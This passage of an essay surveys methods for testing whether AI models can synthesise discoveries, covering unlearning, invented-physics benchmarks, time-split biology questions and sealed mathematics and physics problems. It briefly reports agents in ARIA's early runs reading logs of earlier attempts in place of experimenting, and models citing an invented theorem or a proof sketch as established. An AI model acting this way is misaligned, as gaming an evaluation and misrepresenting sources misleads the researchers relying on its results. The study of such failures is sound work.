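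The result may also depend on whether a model has to choose an answer or write one. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-speaking writers between 1831 and 1930. One test compared the probability a model gave to a genuine period answer with the probabilities it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie did best overall. On questions that required filling a gap in a text, it chose the genuine answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not match commercial systems. A small model might therefore be able to pick out a good explanation that it couldn't have written. Testers could check whether it gives Einstein's theory a higher probability than plausible rivals, but they would have to supply the theory themselves.

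Testers could also learn more from these models by asking for easier discoveries. A model with a 1911 cutoff could be tested on any discovery made since then, including thousands of modest patents that competent engineers could have anticipated. If it succeeded on some of them, testers could see how far its ability extends.

### Removing a discovery from a capable model

Unlearning would avoid the problem of weak models, because the experimenter could start with one of the best. Developers have mostly used unlearning to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information, but Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using it to test for discovery. Yang's proposal has not been tried. Yang calls the work a position paper, and it contains no experiment.

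The experimenter first chooses a target result, $T$, and identifies its *forget-closure*, which is everything the model has to forget so that it cannot simply retrieve $T$. Yang includes direct statements and proofs of $T$, paraphrases, other formulations that give the same answer, intermediate results that imply $T$, and chains of facts from which the model could reconstruct it. The experimenter then alters the model, aiming to erase all of this information rather than just stop the model from expressing it.

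The experimenter then audits the model for remaining knowledge of $T$ by asking about it in different words and through related facts, looking for traces of it in the model's internal activity, and checking whether a little further training brings it back. The experimenter also runs general tests to check that the procedure has not damaged the model's other abilities. Finally, the model receives a set of permitted axioms and tools and has to derive $T$. An external verifier, such as a proof checker for a theorem or a hidden set of test cases for a program, judges the result.

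Yang's example is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a pattern in a text. Suppose the pattern is ABABC and the text is ABABABC. The first four letters match, but the fifth letter of the text is A where the pattern has C. A simple program would move the pattern along by one letter and start comparing again from the pattern's first letter. The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm uses the fact that the matched part, ABAB, ends with the same two letters that begin the pattern. It treats those two letters as already matched and compares the text's fifth letter with the pattern's third, without going back over earlier letters.

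To do this, the algorithm builds a table, called the prefix function, from the pattern alone. For each prefix of the pattern, the table gives the length of the longest shorter prefix that also appears at its end. For ABAB that length is two, because AB appears at both the start and the end. With a pattern of 1,000 letters and a text of a million, the simple method can need almost a billion comparisons, while this one never needs much more than two million. A verifier can check whether a program finds the right matches and runs fast enough, so the test would be easy to score.

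### Where the forgetting should stop

Taken literally, Yang's definition of the forget-closure is too broad. It includes whatever implies the target, but a theorem follows from its axioms, so the axioms would have to be removed too. It also includes chains of facts from which the model could reconstruct the target, and the test is meant to measure whether the model can do that. If the experimenter removed every such chain, no reasoner could pass. Yang avoids this by allowing the model some axioms and tools outside the closure, but doesn't give a rule for choosing them.

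The algorithm example has the same difficulty. Yang would remove all the explanations that lead up to the algorithm and then ask the model to derive it, for instance by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the algorithm's central idea, so a model that still knows it, or sees it mentioned in the question, has little left to derive.

The history of the algorithm doesn't settle the matter either, because its discoverers found it in different ways. James Morris devised it while writing a text editor. Donald Knuth worked it out from a theorem by Stephen Cook about an abstract class of machines. Cook's theorem implies that a fast method exists, so the theorem belongs in the closure under Yang's definition, but removing it would deny the model a result Knuth used.

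Instead of looking for a single correct boundary, an experimenter could remove more in stages and report how the success rate changes.

| What the experimenter removes | What the model still has to find |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's name, code and descriptions | Very little, if it still has the prefix function |
| Also the prefix function and later algorithms built on it | That the pattern can be compared with itself in advance |
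| Also Cook's theorem and related work on machines that read a text once | That a fast method exists at all |
| Also the basic ideas of programming | More than any person has found alone |

Success after the second or third stage would be much better evidence of synthesis than success after the first. The experimenter would have to decide on the stages before seeing any results, because otherwise they would be tempted to call whatever the model managed a discovery.

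The second row also includes later work, which is easy to overlook. The Aho–Corasick algorithm searches for many patterns at once, and with a single pattern it works in essentially the same way as Knuth–Morris–Pratt. A model that still knew Aho–Corasick would not need to rediscover Knuth–Morris–Pratt. A historical cutoff removes such later work automatically, but with unlearning the experimenter has to find all of it.

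The boundary is even harder to draw for an empirical discovery. To make a model forget that fish oil may help Raynaud's patients, the experimenter would remove Swanson's papers, the Albany trial and the reviews that mention them. The experimenter would keep the 1984 paper on fish oil and blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease, since Swanson could have read it. Removing that paper and all other evidence that fish oil affects the blood would leave nothing to connect with the Raynaud's literature.

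### Whether current methods remove anything

The more immediate obstacle is that unlearning does not yet work well on scientific claims. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with 438 claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They took the papers from a public collection used to train the OLMo models. For each claim, they wrote up to eight questions in four formats, including multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, and divided the questions into two sets. They then trained a model to forget the answers in one set and tested it on the other, which it should also fail if it has lost the claim.

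The training follows a standard recipe. It adjusts the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p(a \mid q)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log p(a \mid q)\right]$$

where $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer $a$ to question $q$. The first term makes the answers in the forget set less likely, and the second keeps other answers likely, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Only the listed answers appear in the formula, so the model can satisfy it by avoiding those answers and keeping the knowledge behind them.

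That is mostly what happened with OLMo-3-7B. These are some of the exact-match scores before and after unlearning on the first set of questions, along with scores on the MMLU general knowledge test:

| Model, claims and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science, gradient difference | 94.2% → 58.2% | 89.2% → 88.2% | 58.8% → 56.4% |
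| OLMo, medicine, gradient difference | 78.6% → 35.8% | 66.0% → 61.1% | 58.8% → 57.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine, negative preference | 71.9% → 26.7% | 56.5% → 15.4% | 64.8% → 47.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, retracted papers, negative preference | 84.6% → 33.1% | 76.2% → 12.8% | 64.8% → 51.1% |

In the first row, unlearning lowered the model's score by 36 points on the questions it trained on, but by only one point on other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings.

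The last two rows fit that conclusion less well, because Llama also got much worse on the other questions. But its general knowledge fell by 14 to 17 points, so if it later failed to derive something, that damage could be the reason. Even here, it isn't clear that the model forgot the claims. Most of the question formats offer a fixed choice of answers, so a model that had only forgotten a claim would still guess some of them correctly. In another run on the retracted papers, Llama's score on the questions it trained on fell to 1.8%, far below the score expected from guessing. It seems to have learned to avoid the right answers, or to have stopped answering properly.

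The claims in this study came mostly from little-known papers, and Paul and colleagues found that forgetting worked better for claims less deeply rooted in the training text. The discoveries people want to use in these tests are among the most deeply rooted. Paul and colleagues did not test methods that directly alter a model's internal representations, and those methods may work better.

Until unlearning reliably removes an answer, a model's success afterwards is hard to interpret. In the earlier example, a correct response to a question whose answer was unavailable raised the probability that a system can synthesise from 20% to 86%. If there is a 70% chance that unlearning left the answer retrievable, the same success raises that probability only to 24%. Yang's audits could lower the chance that the answer is still retrievable, but a model trained to avoid certain wordings would pass an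 audit that used those wordings.

An experimenter could instead remove the discovery from the training text and train a new model on what remains. The model would have far more text to learn from than a historical cutoff allows, and no stored answer to suppress. But it would cost as much to train as any other model of its size. It might also reconstruct the discovery from its scattered consequences during training, as Treutlein and colleagues showed models can do with their hidden cities. For general relativity, those consequences include the clock corrections in satellite navigation and most of modern cosmology. If the experimenter leaves them in, the model could work backwards from results that Einstein never had.

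## Invented worlds with unpublished laws

Shalyt and colleagues suggested testing AI systems in artificial worlds with made-up laws of nature. Nobody has published these laws, so the designer has nothing to remove from the model's training data. The designer writes a law into a simulation, gives the model some instruments, and compares its answer with the law. As with City 50337, the designer knows the answer and no document states it, but here the model has to gather the evidence itself.

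### Gravity with a different exponent

In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two masses falls with the square of the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) changed the exponent on distance in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 1.5 and hid the new law in a simulation. A model chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulation returns the force. Doubling the distance would cut the force to 25% under Newton's law, but cuts it only to about 35% in the simulation, because $2^{-1.5} \approx 0.354$. If the measurements contain no errors, a model can work out the exponent from this one comparison, while a model that recites the textbook law gets it wrong.

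Other versions require better experiments. In the hardest version of this law, the force depends on $(m_1 + m_2)^2$ instead of $m_1 m_2$. A model that always made the two masses equal would measure a force proportional to $4m^2$. Since it doesn't know the constant $G$, it could not distinguish this from the ordinary law, in which the force is proportional to $m^2$. Tripling one of the two equal masses would distinguish the laws, because the product triples while the square of the sum quadruples.

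Zheng and colleagues altered 12 laws, each in three ways and at three levels of difficulty, to produce 108 new laws. They placed each new law in three settings. In the simplest setting, the model measures the quantity in the law directly. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system, so the model might have to infer an altered formula for the speed of sound from the time an echo takes to return. The model gets up to 10 rounds of experiments, with up to 20 measurements in each.

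Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models. The best, GPT-5, found the right formula in 72.9% of the 324 tasks, but in 29.9% of the hardest ones. It could not have recalled these formulas, so the result is good evidence that it can infer a law from measurements. However, the measurements were unusually clean. When Zheng and colleagues added random errors at a level of 0.0001, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5-mini fell by 13–15%. Laboratory instruments often have much larger errors.

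### Adding a new term to a published formula

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues present SciLaws-Bench, which stays closer to real science and also measures how much the models already know. It contains 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, drawing on 381 papers and about 8 million data points. Each problem comes with at least one published formula and appears in two settings.

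In the first setting, called Real, a model receives actual data and tries to find a formula that predicts further data better than the best published one. The published formula is only a baseline to beat, so there is no answer key.

In the second, called Parallel, the model queries a simulator that follows a newly written law. Several AI agents each propose a change to a published formula. For a formula that predicts how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground, for example, the change was an extra term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel. After screening the proposals, a judge picks one for its simplicity and physical plausibility. Huang and colleagues then fit the new law to the real data and add noise that resembles the scatter in those data. The model starts with no observations and has at most 10 rounds of queries. A second judge scores its answer on five levels:

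| Score | What the model recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant |
| 0.25 | The right variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The full new law |

### Sorting problems by what models already know

Before giving a model any data, Huang and colleagues tested whether it could recall the published formula. This test is a form of the no-evidence baseline. They told the model which quantity to predict, listed the input variables with their units and typical ranges, and asked for the standard formula. They asked five times and counted the formula as recalled if at least three answers had the same structure as the published one.

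All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems, only some did for 61, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44.1%, and GPT-4o-mini the fewest, 15.3%. Huang and colleagues confirmed that the audit picks up familiar formulas by running it on a set of textbook equations with ten OpenAI models. Those models recalled 58.8% of the textbook equations on average, compared with 28.3% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

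The simulator results show why the sorting is useful. The models recovered at least the published formula 92% of the time on the 11 problems whose formula every model recalled, and 61% of the time on the 46 that none recalled. But they recovered the full new law in only 12–13% of cases, whether or not they had recalled the published formula. One of the 11 familiar problems concerns the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All fourteen models recovered the published law, but none found what the agents had added.

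A single average would hide this difference. A model would average 0.5 whether it submitted the published formula for every problem or found the full law in half the problems and nothing in the others. Seven of the fourteen models averaged between 0.47 and 0.53, so a tester has to count full recoveries separately to tell these cases apart. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a full law, while GPT-6, the best model, did so in 42% of problems. On the 46 problems that no model recalled, GPT-6 recovered the full law in 39%, or about 18. It should have done much worse there if its success had depended on knowing the published formulas.

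Knowing a formula may discourage a model from looking further. Of the attempts that recovered the published formula, about 14% on familiar problems and 20% on unfamiliar ones also found the rest of the law. But there were only 11 familiar problems, and the agents may have written harder additions for them.

The 61% is harder to interpret. The models may have rediscovered those published formulas by inferring them from the simulator's responses. But the audit prompted models for the most commonly cited formula, so a model that could recall two might have given the other one. The simulator's law could also start from a different published formula than the one in the audit, because Huang and colleagues chose the two by different criteria. When they relaxed the audit to accept any published formula that fitted the data well, the recall rate rose by only about half a percentage point. This is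 some reassurance, although only 16 problems had more than one such formula.

The 12–13% figure depends on a language model's judgment of whether an answer contained all of the added terms or only most of them. On a sample of 135 answers, the model's score matched that of a panel of five experts exactly 66.7% of the time and was within one level 98.5% of the time. Some answers that scored 1 may therefore deserve 0.75, and some that scored 0.75 may deserve 1.

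### Whether familiar laws get in the way

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, tested directly whether knowing a law makes it harder to find an altered one. They built two simulated worlds for each law, one that follows it and one that follows an altered version, with the same instruments and the same rules for experiments. In one condition, the model receives four measurements chosen in advance and has to give the exact formula. These are the average success rates of nine models:

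| Source of the law | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| 20 classical laws | 58.6% | 0% |
| 24 laws from papers published between April and September 2026 | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Four measurements seldom determine an exact formula with several inputs, so memory probably accounts for much of the 58.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same memory keeps models from accepting the altered classical laws. The score of zero fits that explanation, but those laws may also have been harder to find than the altered recent ones, or four measurements may have been too few for anyone to find them. When the models could choose their own experiments, the best one found 16.7% of the altered recent laws and still only 1.7% of the altered classical ones, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Testing someone who had never learned the classical laws would help show how much harder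 the altered versions are.

Zhao and colleagues correctly object that SciLaws-Bench's two settings use different data and scoring, so a model's accuracy in one cannot be compared with its accuracy in the other. This doesn't affect the comparison between published formulas and full new laws, because both are tested in the simulator setting.

They also include a condition that SciLaws-Bench lacks, in which the model has to guess the hidden law without any measurements. SciLaws-Bench needs this control because AI agents chose its new terms to be plausible, and another model might find the same terms plausible. For example, the extra term in the earthquake formula resembles terms seismologists have long used in other formulas, so a model could add it from memory.

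### Albert and its five worlds

These tests give a model the inputs and the task of finding one formula. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a looser test. ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, built a system called Albert and put it in five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world had about five rules, all unlike those on Earth, and three to six instruments.

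Albert divides the work among several copies of a language model. One explores the world, and another reads the records and proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them. A third chooses which experiment to do next, and a fourth carries it out. This continues until the third copy decides the theory is complete or 24 hours have passed.

The results varied greatly by world. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world, but with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found only two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds included some rules that no model ARIA tried was able to find.

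These numbers probably overstate what a single run achieves, because ARIA ran each model three times in each world and reported the best run. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finding each of five rules in any one run, independently of the others. It would find an average of two rules per run, but 2.9 in the best of three runs.

ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules. A system that submitted five correct rules would get full marks even if it submitted 20 false ones with them. The longer list would be much less useful to a scientist, who would have to test all 25 rules.

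In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts when they could reach them, instead of discovering the rules through experiments. ARIA points out that this is not irrational, because old logs are useful evidence. But an agent that copies a rule from a log has retrieved it, even though the rule was unpublished and absent from the training data. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another. An invented law rules out only recall from training, so the designer also has to control which files the system can open during the test.

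### Noticing that there is something to explain

Albert's instructions said there were hidden rules to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, left this out. They put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them to explore freely. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics.

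In one room, a force pushed a red ball northward, and any push or throw of an object paused the force for ten units of time. GPT-6 Astra was preparing a different experiment when it noticed the ball start to move. It dropped its plan, measured the delay, checked whether pushing a blue ball also caused a delay, and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and continued with its original plan.

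GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models made none. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room, its rate rose to 28.6%. Most of the other tests include such hints, so their scores do not show whether a model would have started looking without them.

The zeros for the other models partly reflect a strict standard. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported every claim with recorded experiments. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of its runs but scored zero because none of its reports passed the second check, which is a failure of scientific method.

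The room with ordinary physics adds a penalty for false rules, which Albert's scoring lacked. Across all twelve models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports from this room because they claimed altered laws that did not exist or gave unsupported explanations of normal behaviour. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. The judge rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's reports from this room.

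### How different the invented laws are

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object that the invented laws are small variations on known ones. A model tested on gravity with an exponent of 1.5 can take from the known law which variables matter and roughly how they combine, so it only has to correct a number. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier interactive benchmarks and offers stranger worlds, with hidden particle types, forces that change over time, and extra dimensions.

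A new combination of familiar parts may take little insight to find. *ALDER* (2026) describes 60 hidden laws built from new pairings of familiar mathematical components. A conventional curve-fitting program, which selects a few terms from a fixed list, recovered 28.3% of them. The program had no scientific papers to draw on, so it certainly didn't retrieve the laws, but few people would call it a scientist. Gangloff's objection to searches among things of a fixed type applies here. Success in these worlds still counts as synthesis, but a tester should also report how well a simple search does on the same laws.

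Making the laws stranger can also make them physically implausible, which Zheng and colleagues warn may be true of some of their altered laws. One of their heat-conduction laws adds the cross-sectional area of a material to the temperature difference across it, although the two have different units. A physicist would normally reject such a formula at once, so a model that does the same would be at a disadvantage. SciLaws-Bench avoids this problem by requiring plausible laws, though these are easier to guess.

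Designers also have to describe an invented world in concepts they already have, which limits how strange it can be. Physicists have written for decades about features as unusual as hidden particles and extra dimensions, so a model has templates for them. An invented world could therefore hardly test Zahavy's claim that models cannot propose a kind of cause for which language has no template.

### Laws written and judged by models

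In several of these tests, language models wrote the laws, judged the answers, or did both.

| Test | Who wrote the hidden laws | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | People with Physics Olympiad backgrounds | A language model |
| Huang and colleagues, simulator setting | AI agents | GPT-5.4-mini |
| ARIA | ARIA, perhaps with help from models | GPT and Gemini models, with people checking many results |
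| Yang and colleagues | A language model | GPT-6.1 Sol |

ARIA raises the concern that models may have an unfair advantage in worlds that models helped to create. Models trained on much the same text would probably invent similar laws when asked for surprising ones, so one model's invention may be among another's first guesses. In the free-exploration test, the only model that made discoveries, GPT-6 Astra, also reviewed the tools the explorers built, and its judge came from the same company. Neither fact shows that the test was unfair, but a tester could check by having people write some of the laws and comparing success rates on those laws and the model-written ones.

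Invented laws are also no longer unpublished once their designers describe them. The NewtonBench paper prints all 108 of its altered laws, so a model trained since October 2025 may have learned that one version of gravity in the benchmark has an exponent of 1.5. Researchers still test newer models on the benchmark, as in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). ARIA keeps the details of its worlds secret so that models can't learn them in training, and *EvoSCM* (2026) reports that 11 of the 22 worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* are private. Designers can also alter a published law again, for example by changing the exponent to 1.7.

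### Learning nothing about nature

The answer in an invented world is new to the system, but the designer already knows it, so a correct answer adds nothing to human knowledge. As in the training experiments, the designer also guarantees that an answer exists. Here the designer further guarantees that the instruments can reveal the answer and that it has a reasonably short formula.

The Real setting of SciLaws-Bench is the exception among these tests, because a formula that beats the published one could be new. Models beat the best published formula on 12% of the problems whose formula they all recalled, and on 36% of the problems whose formula none of them recalled. For GPT-6, the figures were 36% and 59%. The gap may be partly because famous formulas are harder to improve on. For instance, on a problem about how gravity varies with latitude, GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula and only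 matched it.

But a formula that predicts better is not necessarily closer to the true law. Qwen3.7-Max's formula for how gold absorbs neutrons fitted the data better than any other model's, yet it included an absorption peak that does not appear in the data. Across the 118 problems, how well GPT-6's formulas fitted the real data was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much of the simulator's law it recovered. Huang and colleagues could tell that a model had found the right law only in the simulator, where they already knew the answer.

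## Results known to a few people and not yet published

A result that researchers have obtained but not yet published concerns the real world, unlike an invented law, and the researchers can supply the answer key. Testers can wait for publication and then question a model that finished training earlier, or ask the researchers to withhold the answer until the system has replied.

### Questions newer than the model

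In a *time split*, the tester waits for findings to be published after a model's knowledge cutoff, turns them into questions, and compares the model's answers with the papers. Tests of historical models work the same way with a much older cutoff, but a recent cutoff lets the tester use the strongest models available. However, the questions soon become unusable for newer models. A finding published in January is a fair question only for models that finished training before January, and any search tool they use must be limited to material from before then.

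An early example was BrainBench (2024), by Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues. They paired the abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with a copy altered to report different results, and the model had to pick the real one. Models chose correctly more often than neuroscientists did. But the model is shown the right answer, and a guess succeeds half the time.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, ask for the answer itself, and they automate the whole process so they can add new questions every month. Their benchmark, DBench-Bio, uses abstracts from biology journals in the top quarter of their field by citation impact. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turns each abstract into one question and its answer, then discards pairs that are unclear, off-topic or about a side issue. The first two editions had 4,231 questions from December 2025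 and 3,791 from January 2026, in 12 fields. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scores the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the conclusion in the abstract. Human experts rated a sample, and the model's ratings were close to theirs.

None of the eleven models did well. GPT-5.2 scored highest, and mathematical and computational biology was the hardest field. Letting GPT-5-mini search older papers made little difference by itself, but the model did better when it could alternate between searching and reasoning. On the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a test of established knowledge, the reasoning models scored above 90%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are good at retrieval and weak at discovery. All eleven models date from 2025, so their conclusion may not hold for the strongest models now.

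Their examples suggest that the scores may also be low because some questions can't be answered without experiments. One question asks how a protein from a pipefish strengthens immunity, and the expected answer names particular enzymes that the researchers identified in the laboratory. Probably nobody could have derived those enzymes from older papers. Another question, also based on a new abstract, asks how cancer cells evade the immune system, but its answer lists mechanisms that were already well known and could be found in a textbook. Biologists who had not read the papers could try the same questions. If they did no better than the models, the low scores would be weak evidence about the models' reasoning.

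The questions also contain hints. For example, "How does Brusatol (BRU) inhibit gastric cancer progression?" reveals that the drug inhibits it, which may have been the main thing the researchers set out to learn.

### How a result gets out before its official date

Other people can often learn of a result months before a journal publishes it, because biologists post preprints and present unfinished work at conferences. DBench-Bio dates a paper by its entry into PubMed, which may come long after a preprint, so a model released in November 2025 could have learned a "January 2026" finding from a preprint posted in spring 2025. A tester can search preprint servers and conference programmes for each finding. The research group's own earlier papers are harder to deal with, because researchers usually build on their last result and may already have published most of the reasoning.

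This complicates the best-known test of an AI system on an unpublished biological result. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but takes its tail, the part that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA, from a virus. The same cf-PICIs turn up in different species of bacteria. The group had found that this happens because the shells can join with tails from many different viruses, and the tail determines which species the particle can enter.

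Before publishing this, Penadés put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, in which several copies of the Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. He included a short background and some references. Within days it returned a ranked list, and the first hypothesis was that the shells interact with tails from a wide range of viruses. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

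*New Scientist* pointed out in 2025 that the system had also received a paper the group published in 2023. The paper's title already says that this family of elements steals viruses' tails to spread. At the time, the group thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, so the remaining step was to drop that limit. Penadés accepts that all the pieces were in print and credits the system with putting them together. A sceptic can reply that the system may simply have overlooked the limit that had held the group back.

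Both readings are compatible with synthesis, since no source stated the answer. But the step was small, like the one from the 1984 paper on fish oil and peripheral vascular disease to Raynaud's. The question also contained a hint, because anyone who knows that cf-PICIs depend on stolen tails and hears that they reach many species has a reason to think about where the tails come from. A single success also doesn't show how often the system would fail on other groups' unpublished results.

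### Sealing the answers

Penadés had a *sealed answer*, one that a few people know and keep unpublished until the system has replied. Mathematicians have turned this into a regular test called First Proof. For its first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) chose ten questions that had come up in their own research. Most were lemmas, smaller results needed for a larger proof, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. They encrypted their proofs, published the questions, and released the proofs about a week later. Encryption kept the proofs secret and ensured that they couldn't be changed after anyone had seen what the systems produced.

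While choosing the questions, they tried about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI and kept only those for which no model found an existing answer they had not known about. Screening questions this way can leak them. They turned off data sharing for training, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

In the mathematicians' own trials, Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro produced correct answers to only two of the ten questions, and earlier published work could have helped with both. One question was a variant of a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024. The other was to find a faster way to do a large computation with missing data, and the model's method was better than the sealed answer. Tammy Kolda, who contributed that question, then searched for the method's main idea and found it in an older preprint. On a third question, GPT-5.2 Pro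 cited a short sketch of the proof from the contributor's homepage as if it were a full proof.

Outsiders' attempts were harder to judge, because nobody graded them formally or checked how much people had helped. Scientific American reported that companies' internal attempts far outperformed their public models. OpenAI at first believed that five of its proofs were probably correct and later said six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one. In a statement quoted by siliconreckoner in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy. The organisers decided to run the later rounds themselves.

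### Blind referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter procedure of the second round. Contributors could show their problems to an AI system only through a service that kept no data. They also wrote down in advance what was new in their proof and how hard the problem was. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the result followed quickly.

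Each system then had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs much as they would journal submissions. Each proof had two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or if an expert could fix its errors without the corrections needing review. A correct proof could not fail for poor writing or missing citations.

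Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. In the third round, in October 2026, the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long, and each problem was solved correctly by at least one system, according to First Proof (2026). The table gives some results from both rounds.

| System | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
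| UCLA's Moonshot | 5 of 10 | Not entered |
| Princeton's Momus | 1 of 10 | Not entered |
| Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | Not entered | 0 of 10 |

ProofCouncil, built mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, relies mostly on an OpenAI model but also uses models from other companies. In the second round, a fault in OpenAI's service caused it to lose its answer to one problem. Better results did not cost more, as ProofCouncil's bill fell from about $3,200 to $1,888 between the rounds and the bill for OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36.

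These scores don't estimate how many of a mathematician's everyday lemmas a system could prove. Before the second round, the organisers tried the ten problems on several standard models, which solved none of them. The third round also used different problems, which may explain some of the improvement.

### How close the published proofs were

Nature described the second round as the first test to combine research-level questions, formal grading by mathematicians and problems that were absent from the training data. The exact problems were absent, but one was very similar to a published result. Richard Schwartz had proved the conjecture that a smooth paper Möbius band, made by twisting a strip of paper and joining its ends, must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles that may stretch in some directions, so that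 a solver could not simply cite his theorem.

Three systems solved this problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Before the test, Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He had spent about four years on the original, off and on. The systems' proofs count as synthesis because they adapted the argument to a new setting. But only the new proof was kept secret, and the idea that had taken Schwartz so long to find was already published.

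A problem about a heat equation with random noise gave much better evidence. Its contributors had needed four to five weeks and a team with different specialities to prove that the equation cannot settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. ProofCouncil proved this in a different way and also established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. The proof used a known technique, but its argument did not appear in the sealed proof or in any paper the referees mentioned.

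ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on a problem by Larry Guth because it deduced the result from a theorem it had invented. The theorem was essentially equivalent to the statement the model had to prove, and the model attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such theorem. A tester who saw only the citation might have concluded that the answer had leaked.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thinks the problems that no system solved in the second round were further from published work in subject and method, but not necessarily harder (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese news article). The contributors' estimates give her some support. Two systems solved a problem that had taken its contributors four to five months, but none solved Guth's, which had taken him about two weeks of part-time work. If she is right, testers need to report how far each sealed answer is from published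 work as well as how long it took to find.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, applied the idea to theoretical physics. They asked specialists for research problems whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess, and collected 50. Some came from old research notes. More often, the specialist changed a calculation from a recent paper enough to produce a different answer. For example, one published calculation concerned a black hole in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem is to calculate the same quantity in four dimensions. An author of the original paper needed about a day to adapt it.

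A system that repeats the published answer gets the problem wrong. The answers are numbers, so a program can grade them. Chandra and colleagues gave each agent the problems once with internet access and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with internet | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
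| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

On average the agents solved 35.4 problems with the internet and 34.8 without it. With only one run in each condition, even a difference of three problems could be chance. Many problems depend on detailed formulas from particular papers, and the problem statements mostly left these formulas out. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Disconnecting a system from the internet therefore stops it from opening documents there but does little to stop it from recalling what it has memorised. The agents still had to do a new calculation with the formulas they recalled.

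Internet access could also mislead the agents. In the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the paper's formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a related paper although the question gave different ones, a mistake it did not make offline. In these cases the agents retrieved a relevant source but failed to adapt it to the question, which is the step that would have turned retrieval into synthesis.

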